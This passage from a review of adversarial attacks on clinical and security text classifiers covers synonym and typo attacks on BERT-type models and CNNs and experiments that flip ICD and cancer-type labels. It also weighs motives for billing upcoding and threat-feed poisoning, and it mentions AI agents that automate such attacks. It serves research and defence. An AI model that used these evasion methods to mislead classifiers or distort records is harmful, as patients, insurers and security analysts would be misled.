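| SciBERT (trained on scientific papers) | 88% | 53% | 56% | 50% | 43% |
| BioBERT (trained on biomedical papers) | 87% | 51% | 48% | 45% | 48% |
| ClinicalBERT (trained on clinical notes) | 81% | 54% | 58% | 50% | 38% |

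BioBERT and SciBERT, which were trained on specialist text, were more accurate than BERT before the attacks but less accurate after them. Mondal suggests that they are more sensitive to small changes because their training already covered the vocabulary, but she did not test this. On the tweets, BBAEG was again the strongest attack on every model except HAN, where TextFooler did slightly better.

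Two experts in the field then judged 100 altered texts from each attack on each test set. For BBAEG, their answers matched the original label for 94% of the tweets and 90% of the sentences in the other set. For TextFooler, they matched for 85% and 78%. If the experts were right, more than a fifth of TextFooler's altered sentences in the second set were not adversarial examples. That is probably an overestimate, since experts also disagree with some labels on unaltered text, and Mondal's comparison does not include that rate of disagreement.

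Replacing words with medical synonyms lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points by itself, and scrambling letters alone lowered it by about 38. The synonyms were therefore not essential to the attack's strength, but the experts found the text with synonyms more natural than the misspelt versions.

Whether a listed synonym is acceptable also depends on the label. BBAEG replaced "pulmonary eosinophilia" with "Loeffler Syndrome", which doctors normally use for one form of it, and "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", a term psychiatrists abandoned long ago. Neither swap changes whether the sentence reports harm from a drug. But a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes might need a different code for the narrower disease, and the first swap would then fail the last condition of the formal test.

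### How often the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. Morris and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

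The two results are compatible. A reader can often tell whether a mangled review is favourable, because a label with only two values can stay correct even after heavy changes to the text. The histology field in the SEER reports has 599 possible labels, and far fewer changes to a report would leave its label correct.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the levels at which people agreed that the meaning was intact. They also added a grammar checker. The attack success rate on five tasks fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. They conclude that models are relatively robust to word substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. Their conclusion applies to general English and to the replacements TextFooler can find. Such strict limits may also reject valid changes, such as replacing a medical term with its everyday equivalent.

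Synonym substitution attacks have few true synonyms to choose from. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined lists of 30 candidate replacements for words in news articles. The lists from TextFooler's embeddings contained about one synonym each, and it usually matched a different sense of the word, like "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". The lists from BERT contained even fewer synonyms and occasionally an antonym. An older attack that uses a thesaurus did little better, since only about 20% of the 26,600 words it replaced received a synonym in the right sense.

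The search makes this worse because it keeps whichever replacement moves the score, and replacements that change the meaning are likely to do so. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of film-style sentences before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of the original sentences, but in only 71% of those the researchers had constructed so that the swap would fool the model.

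### Why a similarity score can't settle it

A word's embedding depends on the words that appear near it. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" both occur near "blood pressure", "mmHg" and the names of heart drugs, so training tends to give them similar embeddings, although hypertension calls for lowering blood pressure and hypotension for raising it. TextFooler's word embeddings are adjusted to push antonyms apart, and Chiang and Lee found that they separate antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly in general English. But the adjustment relies on lists of known antonyms, and a list made for everyday language may lack the clinical ones.

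Sentence embeddings have a further problem, which a simplified calculation illustrates. Suppose that a text has n words, that each word's embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and that the text's embedding is their sum. Replacing one word with a completely unrelated one leaves n − 1 words in common, so that

$$\cos(x,x')=\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For a sentence of 20 words the cosine is 0.95, and for a note of 500 words it is 0.998. Even under the strict limit of 0.98, any single-word substitution would pass in a text of 50 words or more. Real sentence encoders are more complex than a sum, but Chiang and Lee observed a similar pattern. Sentences with antonyms substituted scored about as high as sentences with synonyms. Substituting random common words usually left the score above 0.80, and many attacks set the limit at 0.85 or lower. Comparing only the 15 words around the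 change, as TextFooler does, reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it.

Technical text has the same problem. Changing "before 4.2" to "after 4.2" in a bulletin's description of the affected versions alters only one word, but it identifies a different group of customers as needing the update. An analyst who compared the two bulletins would notice the change at once, but one who saw only the altered bulletin would have no reason to doubt it.

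Two sentences can score as very similar even when they name different diseases or chemicals. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, attacked models that mark the names of diseases and chemicals in a text. They replaced each name with another of the same type, so "disease" was still the correct label for the new word. On two biomedical test sets, more than 99% of the names that the models had marked correctly could be replaced with one that they got wrong. The median similarity between the old and new sentences was 0.95 to 0.96, partly because Dirkson and colleagues had discarded everything below 0.8 and kept the most similar of the successful swaps. About half of these sentences would pass a limit of 0.95 despite naming a different disease or chemical. They are valid adversarial examples for a model that marks names, but not for one that assigns diagnoses, because a sentence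 with a different disease describes a different case.

In other places, a large change of meaning is harmless. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) altered multiple-choice questions from medical exams by replacing only a wrong answer. For their main tests, they drew on lists of more than 2,300 drug names and 9,800 disease names. In their illustration, a woman on an antidepressant develops a severe headache after a wine tasting, and the question is which measurement is most likely to be high. The model stopped choosing blood pressure, the correct answer, after "parathyroid hormone" replaced "creatine phosphokinase" among the wrong answers. The two substances have little in common, but such a replacement leaves the correct answer unchanged unless it happens to be correct as well.

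### Hard cases

Four terms help sort the changes that occur in practice. Noise is a change that is not intended to mislead. Falsification is a deliberate change that makes a genuine record untrue. Fabrication is inventing a record that has no genuine original. An adversarial edit is a deliberate change that produces an adversarial example. The same edit can be both a falsification and an adversarial edit, because a label usually depends on only some of the facts in a text.

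| Change | Is the original label still correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Hypotension" for "hypertension" | Not if the label is the diagnosis | False record if deliberate, noise if a slip |
| "Denies" dropped before "hitting head" | Yes for "fall", no for "no head injury" | False record if deliberate, and also an adversarial example if the fall classifier then errs |
| Another drug's name for "warfarin" | Yes for "fall", not for the patient's medication | The same |
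| One digit changed in a CVE number | Often for "urgent", not for the identity of the flaw | False record if deliberate, noise if a slip |
| A paragraph pasted in twice | Yes | Noise, or an adversarial example if deliberate and successful |
| Truthful wording chosen to raise a bill | Depends on the coding rules | Adversarial example only if the model assigns a code that the facts don't support |
| A wholly invented report | There is no original | Fabrication |

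The label has to be chosen before an edit can be called adversarial, as the word "denies" in the nurse's note shows. Without it, the note claims that the patient hit her head while taking a drug that slows clotting. A classifier for head injuries should then change its answer, but the fall classifier should not, since she was on the floor either way. If the fall classifier's score drops below the threshold, the edit has produced both an adversarial example and a dangerous false record. Replacing "warfarin" with the name of an antibiotic can do the same, because the note still describes a fall but no longer tells the next doctor about the risk of bleeding. Someone who measures only the fall classifier's errors would count this as a substitution that leaves the meaning intact.

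A CVE number is the public identifier of a known software flaw. Changing one digit makes it refer to a different flaw or to none. An analyst who reads the description may still see that the bulletin is urgent, so the change counts as adversarial if it makes a classifier label the bulletin "routine". But a program that uses the number to find which machines need the update will search for the wrong flaw, even if the classifier labels the bulletin correctly.

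A duplicated paragraph adds no facts. Hospital staff routinely create such copies by carrying old notes forward, which is why researchers have studied them as a problem in their own right. But a copy can add hundreds of words, which makes it a far larger change than "hypotension" when measured by changed characters. If a classifier accepts 512 tokens and a 200-token paragraph appears twice, the second copy can push up to 200 later tokens past the limit. Someone who deliberately duplicated a paragraph to push the mention of the fall out of the classifier's input would have made an adversarial example without altering any of the original words.

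In billing, the writer's intention is especially likely to mislead us about whether a change is adversarial. A doctor may choose one accurate term over another because it leads to a better-paid code. If the patient's condition meets the rules for that code, the classifier's label is correct and the wording is not adversarial. If the condition doesn't meet the rules but the wording still leads the classifier to assign the code, the record is an adversarial example, even though it contains no false sentence. Only a coder who knows the rules and the patient's record can tell the two cases apart.

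A wholly invented report doesn't fit the formal test, because there is no original x from which to measure a distance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition that includes it: any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They argue that much of the research on small changes has no realistic attacker in mind, since few attackers care how close their text is to some earlier one. They distinguish five situations by what the attacker may submit:

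- a change that nobody could notice, which is hardly possible in text because a reader can compare the words
- any change that preserves the content, such as a reworded Norvane bulletin
- any input that looks genuine, such as an invented bulletin in the usual format
- any input that carries a required payload, such as a phishing email that must still contain its link
- any input at all

Most research has dealt with the first two, but *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) reports that research has begun to extend to the next two.

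Even the broader definition leaves open whether a model makes a mistake when it accepts fabricated text. Suppose someone invents a flaw in the Norvane gateway and publishes a convincing bulletin about it. The classifier labels it "urgent", as would any analyst who had only the text. The label is right if it means "this text describes an urgent flaw" but wrong if it means "we have an urgent flaw to fix", and in that case more careful reading could not have prevented the error. Researchers have generated false threat reports of this kind, and detecting one requires checking something outside the text, such as the manufacturer's own list of flaws.

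## Who could tamper with the text, and what they would gain

The likelihood of an attack depends on whether the attacker can write into the text that the classifier reads, how much they know about the model, what they gain from a wrong label, and how likely they are to be caught. A nurse who tampers with a patient's note risks her job, while someone who publishes a fake bulletin about the Norvane gateway risks little, so the two attacks are not equally likely even if both classifiers are equally easy to fool.

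### Who can write in a medical record

Patients write little of their own record, but they write portal messages, and telemedicine relies on what they report about themselves. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. Patients rarely know anything about the model, although someone who writes often could learn which words get a quick reply. Patients risk little, because it is hard to prove that someone exaggerated their pain.

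Clinicians write most of the record as part of their job. They usually have black-box access to the model, so a doctor who sees which code a summary produced could reword the summary and try again. The doctor might do this to get a better-paid code, to get approval for a treatment that the insurer would otherwise refuse, or to keep a patient's fall out of the ward's statistics. But the record carries the doctor's name, so a false entry can be traced to them and end their career.

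Billing staff work with the codes. Many health systems pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of stays with similar costs. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* explains that the hospital lists every diagnosis and procedure in a discharge chart, and a program called a grouper uses the chart to assign the DRG. One extra diagnosis can move a stay into a better-paid group. Choosing codes that pay more than the facts justify is called upcoding. According to the paper, honest mistakes are the more likely explanation in public hospitals, while private hospitals may do it for profit. Billing staff also see which claims an insurer rejects, so each claim also serves as a query to the insurer's software.

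When an insurer pays a hospital, it gains if a classifier finds less illness. But in Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for sicker members, so the insurer gains if a classifier finds more. An insurer that runs its own model doesn't need to tamper with the text, because it can change the model's threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a hypothetical rule that obliges insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms the diagnosis. An insurer could then alter the images of mild cases to prevent the model from confirming them.

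Vendors may control the training data or the model, which would let them plant a backdoor. Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually assume a vendor will run the model honestly but may be curious about the data. Intruders have to break in first, and once inside they can make money more directly by locking the hospital's files and demanding a ransom than by changing labels. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also lists drug companies as possible attackers, though not as a known case.

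Few of these people could program an attack like TextFooler, but AI agents may soon do it for them. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three LLMs a clinical prediction model and written instructions for four security tests, two of which search for changes that flip the model's answer. Two of the LLMs completed all 18 of their runs, for less than a dollar each. The prediction models used tables of patient data rather than text, and the agents had the model file, which a clinician usually wouldn't. Still, the experiment suggests that turning a published method into a working program is no longer much of an obstacle.

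Cancer registries run some of the best-documented classifiers in daily use, but an attacker would gain very little by fooling them. A pathologist, for example, earns nothing by hiding a cancer from the Kentucky registry. The financial incentive to tamper is in billing, but it is much less clear how many billing decisions depend on a text classifier.

### The argument from payment

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argue that medical systems are a likely target because so much money depends on what providers write down. US insurers process billions of claims a year, and the codes on a claim determine the payment. Estimates of fraud are rough because undetected fraud can't be counted. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* gives a range of 3% to 10% of US health spending,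 or between $100 billion and almost $400 billion for 2019, and even the lower figure is enough to support the argument.

The 2018 paper adds that providers already shape their records to influence payment. Upcoding is common, and some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. The paper cites a finding that some doctors billed at the highest permitted level more than 90% of the time. The evidence for this premise is also good.

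The argument also depends on software making or screening the payment decision. Finlayson and colleagues report that insurers had already invested heavily in machine learning to process billing codes, and that many were beginning to ask for images and text as proof. In 2018 they predicted that insurers would demand an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses, calling this "seemingly inevitable." For clinical text, software's role in payment decisions is still the premise with the least public evidence.

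It must also be possible to fool the software. In their own experiments, they had full access to three medical image classifiers and reduced the accuracy of each to 0%. For text, they rely on other people's research and a hypothetical example.

They argue that two features of medicine make the problem worse. Experts often disagree about borderline cases, so a cheat who tampers only with those is hard to expose. Hospitals are also slow to update their software, so a known weakness in a classifier could persist for years. In 2013, most US hospitals still used the ninth edition of the ICD, published in 1978, although the tenth had come out in 1990.

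The last premise is that cheats will turn to subtler methods, including adversarial ones, as insurers get better at catching crude fraud. For example, if an insurer requires a photograph of a mole before it pays for removal, a cheat might first send a photograph of someone else's mole. Once the insurer checks whose mole it is, the cheat has a reason to alter a photograph of the patient's own mole instead.

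### Why not simply lie?

A doctor who can reword a record to fool a classifier can instead enter a false diagnosis, which requires no knowledge of the model and also deceives human readers.

Recent billing cases fit the objection. In January 2026 Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that it had billed Medicare Advantage for conditions its patients didn't have. According to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*, the government alleged that Kaiser added roughly half a million diagnoses between 2009 and 2018 and received about $1 billion for them, or some $2,000 each. Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage whistleblower lawsuit* describes the alleged method, in which software searched patients' histories for diagnoses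 Kaiser had not yet submitted, and Kaiser then urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing and called the case a dispute over how to interpret the documentation rules.

In a similar case, The Villages Health, a Florida provider, agreed to pay $542 million after the Justice Department accused it of making up diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024 (Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). A New York insurer and the head of its analytics company will pay up to $100 million over allegations of exaggerated or non-existent conditions (ABC News, 2024, *In Settling Fraud Case, N.Y. Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay Up*). Leaving a wrong code in place can also lead to an accusation. Gleeson (2026), in *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage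 inaccurate diagnoses allegations*, reports on an insurer accused of failing to withdraw inaccurate codes, and the Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026) describes a similar accusation against a non-profit organisation. These allegations were settled without court findings, but none of the alleged conduct required knowing how a classifier weighs words.

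An auditor can check a false entry against other evidence. If a record claims that a patient has diabetes, the auditor can look for blood tests and prescriptions. Truthful wording that happens to change the classifier's label leaves no such contradiction. Finlayson and colleagues described this approach in 2018, using codes or words that are each true but together bring in an unusually high payment.

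The website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay for that combination of codes. Doctors could instead bill for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, and every code on the claim would still be true. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey zone between fraud and good practice, since it also helps patients get their treatment covered.

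In their hypothetical example for text, an insurer's model rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse as high. The doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and the rating drops to low. "Lumbago" is just an older term for pain in the lower back. But the American version of the ICD treats alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as separate diagnoses, so replacing one with the other might make the record false.

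The nurse's note is a clearer example. Suppose the hospital uses its classifier to count falls and penalises wards that have too many. A nurse who leaves a fall out of the note puts the patient at serious risk, because nobody would know to check for a bleed. If she instead describes the fall truthfully in words that the classifier misses, she keeps it out of the statistics while still informing the next doctor, and nobody could accuse her of a false entry.

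Whether truthful wording is the better choice for a cheat depends on how often auditors catch false entries. Let g be the gain from a wrong label, s the chance that the attempt works, q the chance that someone catches the cheat, and P the penalty. The expected gain is

$$E = s\,g - q\,P$$

Suppose g is $2,000, as in the Kaiser allegations, and P is $30,000. A truthful rewording might work half the time and carry a 0.5% risk, for an expected gain of $850. A false entry might work 95% of the time. If its risk is 5%, its expected gain is only $400, so rewording is better. If its risk is 1%, its expected gain is $1,600, so the false entry is better. With these invented numbers, the two expected gains are equal when the false entry's risk is 3.5%.

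The Kaiser case suggests that lying often carries little risk. The alleged scheme ran for about a decade, and the settlement was little more than half of the alleged gain. As long as lying pays this well, few cheats have a reason to study classifiers. However, settlements only involve people who were caught, and people who manipulate a classifier with truthful wording would rarely be among them.

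Truthful wording also protects an individual better than an organisation. The Kaiser lawsuits came from whistleblowers, including a doctor and an employee who trained doctors in coding. A billing department that systematically searched for wording to fool an insurer would leave behind software, emails and witnesses, even if every sentence in its records were true.

### Attack or workaround?

A doctor who rewords a record may also be correcting the model's mistake. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, calls this a workaround and describes it as the opposite of an adversarial example. In the notation of the formal test, a workaround is a change for which

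$$f(x)\neq y,\qquad f(x')=y,\qquad c(x)=c(x')=y$$

Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and writes whatever phrases will get the prescription past the insurer's model. If the doctor is right about the patient, the model misclassifies the original text and gets the altered one right, so the change is a workaround rather than an attack. Slee argues that nobody can tell the two apart when nobody can establish the correct label.

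This matters less for a tumour's site, which a second pathologist can usually check, than for a patient's need for pain relief. Slee also objects that treating doctors as the likely attackers takes the insurer's side, because insurers can game the system too, for instance by refusing valid claims in the hope that few patients will appeal. Finlayson and colleagues mention the insurers' motives, but their proposals mainly address tampering by those who supply the data.

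### Has anyone attacked a clinical text classifier?

There appears to be no public record of an adversarial attack on a clinical text classifier in use. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sophisticated adversarial attacks had yet to be found anywhere in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, said something similar about adversarial examples in general. The billing cases since then involve false or unsupported codes, a kind of fraud that predates the classifiers.

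The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. If Eniolade is right that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, they would probably mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error. In the example of the fall, the hospital would see a missed case and a truthful note, but no evidence of the nurse's intention.

### Outsiders write the input in security

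Security classifiers are designed to process text from attackers. Criminals write the phishing emails that a filter has to recognise. An intruder chooses the names of the files and programs that later appear in an alert. Anyone can publish a post that ends up in a threat intelligence feed.

Security teams could reduce the last of these risks by reading only sources they trust, but they would lose some early warnings. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites research that found tweets about a security flaw up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database published it.

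Shafee and colleagues describe what an attacker might know as a list of five items:

$$\kappa = (D, X, f, L, w)$$

In one scenario, the attacker has no access to the training data D, the features X that the model uses, the learning algorithm f, the objective L that training optimises, or the finished parameters w. But public posts and vulnerability databases probably overlap with D, so the attacker can train a substitute model on them. If a team uses an open-source tool such as TRAM without changes, the attacker can run an exact copy.

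The effort an attack takes depends on the attacker's goal. Shafee and colleagues rate evasion as the easiest attack, because public tools are enough. Flooding, in which the attacker overwhelms analysts with false reports, takes sustained activity. Poisoning is the hardest, since the false texts must get past the analysts and into the next round of training data.

Attackers may want errors in either direction. A phisher wants the label "harmless" so that the message gets through. Shafee and colleagues mostly study the opposite error, where text about no real threat gets the label "security-related". These false alarms waste analysts' time and can distract them from a real attack, but the attacker benefits only if they have something to hide or want to harm the team. A software maker could have a less obvious motive. The company behind the Norvane gateway might word its bulletin so that the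 flaw sounds routine, without writing anything false.

Outsiders can also afford to fail. A blocked email costs almost nothing, and its sender may be anonymous and live in another country. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each email has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a filter that blocks one email will probably block a similar one. A doctor could not retry this many times, because submitting 50 versions of the same discharge summary would attract attention long before the last one.

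Shafee and colleagues write that criminals repeatedly claim major data breaches that turn out to be invented or based on old leaks, and that these claims often reach threat feeds before anyone has checked them. They cite the car rental company Europcar, which in January 2024 denied a breach of 50 million users' data and called the data fake. One case doesn't show how often feeds pass on false claims, and the people making them may care more about selling the supposed data than about fooling a classifier. Shafee and colleagues say that confirmed cases of attackers deliberately poisoning a threat intelligence platform are rarely made public. Since 2025, security researchers have also reported malicious files and emails containing text meant to influence AI analysers.

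| | Health care | Security | Evidence or plausibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing into the input | Mainly staff, though patients write portal messages | Anyone who can post, send an email or trigger an alert | Evidence, from how the systems work |
| Knowledge of the model | Staff see some labels, and billing staff see rejected claims | Attackers can build a substitute or copy an open-source tool | Plausibility, supported by experiments |
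| Motive | Higher payment, access to treatment, avoiding blame | Getting an attack through, distracting analysts, selling fake data | Evidence for billing fraud, phishing and false breach claims; plausibility for vendors, drug companies and software makers |
| Risk of discovery | Named authors, audits and whistleblowers, but cases can take years | Low for an anonymous outsider, and failure is cheap | Evidence of slow enforcement in billing; plausibility in security |
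| Preferring adversarial text to a plain lie | Only if auditors often catch false entries | Often, because the text has to get past a filter | Plausibility in health care; evidence from spam and phishing in security |
| Incidents | Billing fraud, but no known attack on a text classifier in service | False breach claims and text aimed at AI analysers | Evidence, though victims may not notice or report attacks |

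## Experiments on clinical text classifiers

There is no documented attack on a clinical text classifier in use, so the evidence on how these models fail comes from researchers who attacked their own copies. Many of these researchers used MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The earliest experiments are from 2020, and the first two described below attacked a network design older than BERT.

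### Typing errors in discharge summaries

Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, attacked a model that assigns ICD-9 codes to discharge summaries. They used only the 50 most common of the 8,921 codes found in the MIMIC-III summaries. They considered rare codes too easy a target, because a model trained on only a few examples of a code relies on a handful of keywords, which anyone could add or delete.

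Their model is a convolutional neural network (CNN). It slides a set of filters over the text, and each filter computes a value for every short run of words. A step called max pooling then keeps only the highest value that each filter reached anywhere in the summary:

$$h_j=\max_i\; g\big(u_j\cdot[e_i,e_{i+1},\dots,e_{i+k-1}]+b_j\big)$$

Here e_i is the embedding of the i-th word, k is the number of words in a run, u_j and b_j are the weights of filter j, and g is a simple fixed function. The scores for the codes depend only on these highest values, so one phrase can decide a code however long the summary is, and changing one word can remove that phrase.

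The attack is white-box. For each word, it computes the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how much changing that word would affect the model's error. It picks the word with the largest gradient and generates every typo that can be made by inserting, deleting or swapping letters or hitting a neighbouring key. It then runs the model on each version, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to another word, until it has misspelt 10, 20 or 30 words. For comparison, Raja and Tuwani also ran the attack on randomly chosen words.

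The experiments measured top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-scoring codes that human coders had also assigned. An average summary has about 1,400 tokens.

| Misspelt words | Share of an average summary | Top-5 precision, words chosen by gradient | Top-5 precision, words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.549 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.462 | 0.574 |
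| 30 | 2.1% | 0.377 | 0.567 |

On clean summaries, about 3.1 of the five codes were correct. Thirty chosen typos reduced that to 1.9, a drop roughly four and a half times as large as the one from thirty typos in random words, which left it at 2.8. The gap was still widening, because each additional ten chosen typos lowered the number of correct codes by about as much as the previous ten, while the effect of random typos levelled off.

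The number of typos in a summary is therefore a poor guide to how badly the model will do on it. A hospital that tested this model on ordinary careless notes would see a loss of about 5 points and might reasonably call the model robust, but it would have learned nothing about how the model handles an attacker who chooses which words to misspell. The difference between the harm from accidental typos and from attacks is probably even larger than the experiment showed, because in the random arm Raja and Tuwani picked each word at random but then kept its most damaging typo, which a doctor would make only by chance.

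The two columns also differ in what the attacker knows. A doctor who wanted to mislead the model but had no access to its gradients would probably get a result between the two. In one summary, the code for mechanical ventilation dropped out of the top five after the attack misspelt "tracheostomy" and "pneumothorax", words a doctor could have guessed without gradients.

The attack was designed only to lower precision, not to produce a particular code. On a few summaries it raised precision instead, in one case from 0.4 to 1.0. Someone who wants a better-paid code needs to cause a specific error, which is harder than causing just any error.

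### Three extra words in a pathology report

Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, also attacked a CNN. Theirs assigns pathology reports from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection, to one of 25 cancer types. Their attack is black-box and needs no queries. It adds the name of a cancer type to the report, and anyone who knows what the classifier is for can guess those names. The micro F1 on clean reports was 0.962. After the attack had added one word three times to each of the 1,272 test reports, it was:

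| Added word | At the beginning | At the end | At random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breast" | 0.246 | 0.234 | 0.719 |
| "sarcoma" | 0.743 | 0.759 | 0.926 |
| "lymphoma" | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.947 |

If each report has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, so adding three words at the end cut the number of correctly classified reports from 1,224 to 297. "Breast" may have worked best because breast cancer is common in these data. The model assigned that label to 134 of the clean reports, compared with 31 for sarcoma and 6 for lymphoma.

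Max pooling would explain why three words in a row did so much more damage than the same three scattered through the report. A filter that responds to "breast" gives its highest value when the word fills its whole window, and max pooling keeps that value whatever else the report contains. It would also explain why adding twenty words at the end did no more damage than adding five (F1 was 0.149 in both cases), if no filter covers more than five words.

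The three stray words do not change the diagnosis, so these reports meet the formal criterion for adversarial examples. But anyone who read a report would notice the words immediately, so the attack could only succeed where the label takes effect before anyone does.

A second attack replaced every cancer name in a report with "breast" and reduced the F1 to 0.377. This result is less meaningful because the attack changes what the report says. If each "lung" in a lung cancer report becomes "breast", the report now describes breast cancer, and the model's new answer fits the altered text. Fatehi and colleagues also scrambled the letters of "breast", "sarcoma" and the leukaemia and lymphoma terms wherever they occurred. The F1 fell only to 0.923 and was identical for all four ways of scrambling, which suggests that the model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word.

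Their defence removes the names of the cancer types from the text. This lowered the F1 on clean reports to 0.954, which means about ten more errors in 1,272 reports. The F1 was the same when the attack added its three words, because the filter deletes exactly those words. An attacker could instead add words that are typical of one cancer but aren't its name, and the filter would not remove them.

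### From convolutional networks to transformers

Two features of these CNNs make them especially easy to attack, and BERT has neither. First, Raja and Tuwani's model replaces every word that occurs fewer than three times in its training data with a single "unknown" token, so a typo can wipe out a word. BERT splits the misspelt word into fragments, some of which may still be informative. Second, the CNNs keep only the highest value per filter, while BERT's final list of numbers draws on the whole text through attention. If a report is longer than 512 tokens, a BERT-type model that processes only the beginning would not receive three words added at the end.

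Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, tested whether transformers fare better. They fine-tuned four BERT-type models on five tasks and attacked them with four published methods, including TextFooler. Character edits lowered the models' scores by 21.0 points on average, and word edits lowered them by 18.9. Transformers are therefore also vulnerable to typos. Moradi and Samwald suggest that a misspelt word produces combinations of word fragments that rarely appeared in the training data.

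One of the attacks, TextBugger, has a white-box version that uses the model's parameters and a black-box version that uses only its scores. Comparing them gives a rough test of how much access to the model matters, and the two were about equally effective. Averaged over all tasks and models, word edits lowered performance by about 20 points in the white-box version and 18 in the black-box version, while character edits lowered it by about 20 and 22 points, respectively.

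These results are limited evidence about hospital notes, because only two of the five biomedical datasets come from clinical records, and those two consist of sentence pairs. The other three come from abstracts of research papers. The largest drops, 25.2 points when characters were changed and 22.8 when words were changed, came on the task most similar to what classifiers do in hospitals and registries, but that task involves labelling single sentences from abstracts as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. On the two clinical datasets, the model with extra training on hospital notes was generally the most robust.

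Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In one example, the model has to decide whether a description of heart tests implies that the patient has an acute STEMI, a type of heart attack. The attack changed "acute" to "severe", and the model switched from "yes" to "neutral". But "acute" means sudden, and a test can show a sudden heart attack without showing a severe one, so the model's new answer is arguably right.

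Moradi and Samwald then retrained the models on a mixture of clean and altered texts, a defence called adversarial training. Scores on altered texts rose by 11.3 points on average, and by about 13 when the mixture contained both character and word edits. The average on altered texts was then about 79%, compared with 88% on clean texts before any attack, so the defence recovered somewhat more than half of the loss. Scores on clean texts also rose, by 2.4 points. The same attack methods produced the altered texts for both training and testing, which favours the defence, much as in the experiment with the filtered cancer names.

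### Noise, repetition and negation

*Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) tested how random, rather than adversarial, changes to text affect three language models trained on hospital notes. The study applied 16 kinds of change, such as typos and abbreviations, across four tasks. One change per text lowered scores by 4 to 9 points, and four changes lowered them by 9 to 15.

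Both studies tested a BERT trained further on MIMIC-III notes, using the same dataset, where the task is to judge whether one clinical sentence follows from another. Their results therefore allow a second comparison of random and deliberate character changes. One random change lowered the model's score by 6.3 points on average, four lowered it by 12.2, and deliberate attacks lowered it by 17.0. The comparison is loose because the attacks could change as many characters as they needed. Still, the gap that Raja and Tuwani found in a CNN seems to exist in transformers too.

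Text length also matters. Thirty typos in random words of a long discharge summary lowered the CNN's score by 5 points, about as much as one random change to a text of a sentence or two lowered the transformers' scores. A long summary usually mentions an important fact more than once, while the classification of a short text may depend on one word. By this reasoning, a few typos should be more likely to change the classification of a patient's two-line portal message than that of a discharge summary.

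A third model in the study, ClinicalELMo, builds its word representations directly from characters, and character noise reduced its performance less than that of the other two. On the sentence task, one change lowered its score by 4.7 points, compared with 6.3 and 6.7 for the others. However, it was the least accurate of the three on clean text.

Duplicated text is common in hospital notes, but Moradi and colleagues tested only its smallest form, a single repeated word, as in "no seizure seizure activity". This repetition lowered the BERT-type model's score by 3.4 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 5.9 when rating how similar two sentences are. The texts were too short to show what happens when a copied paragraph pushes later text out of the model's input.

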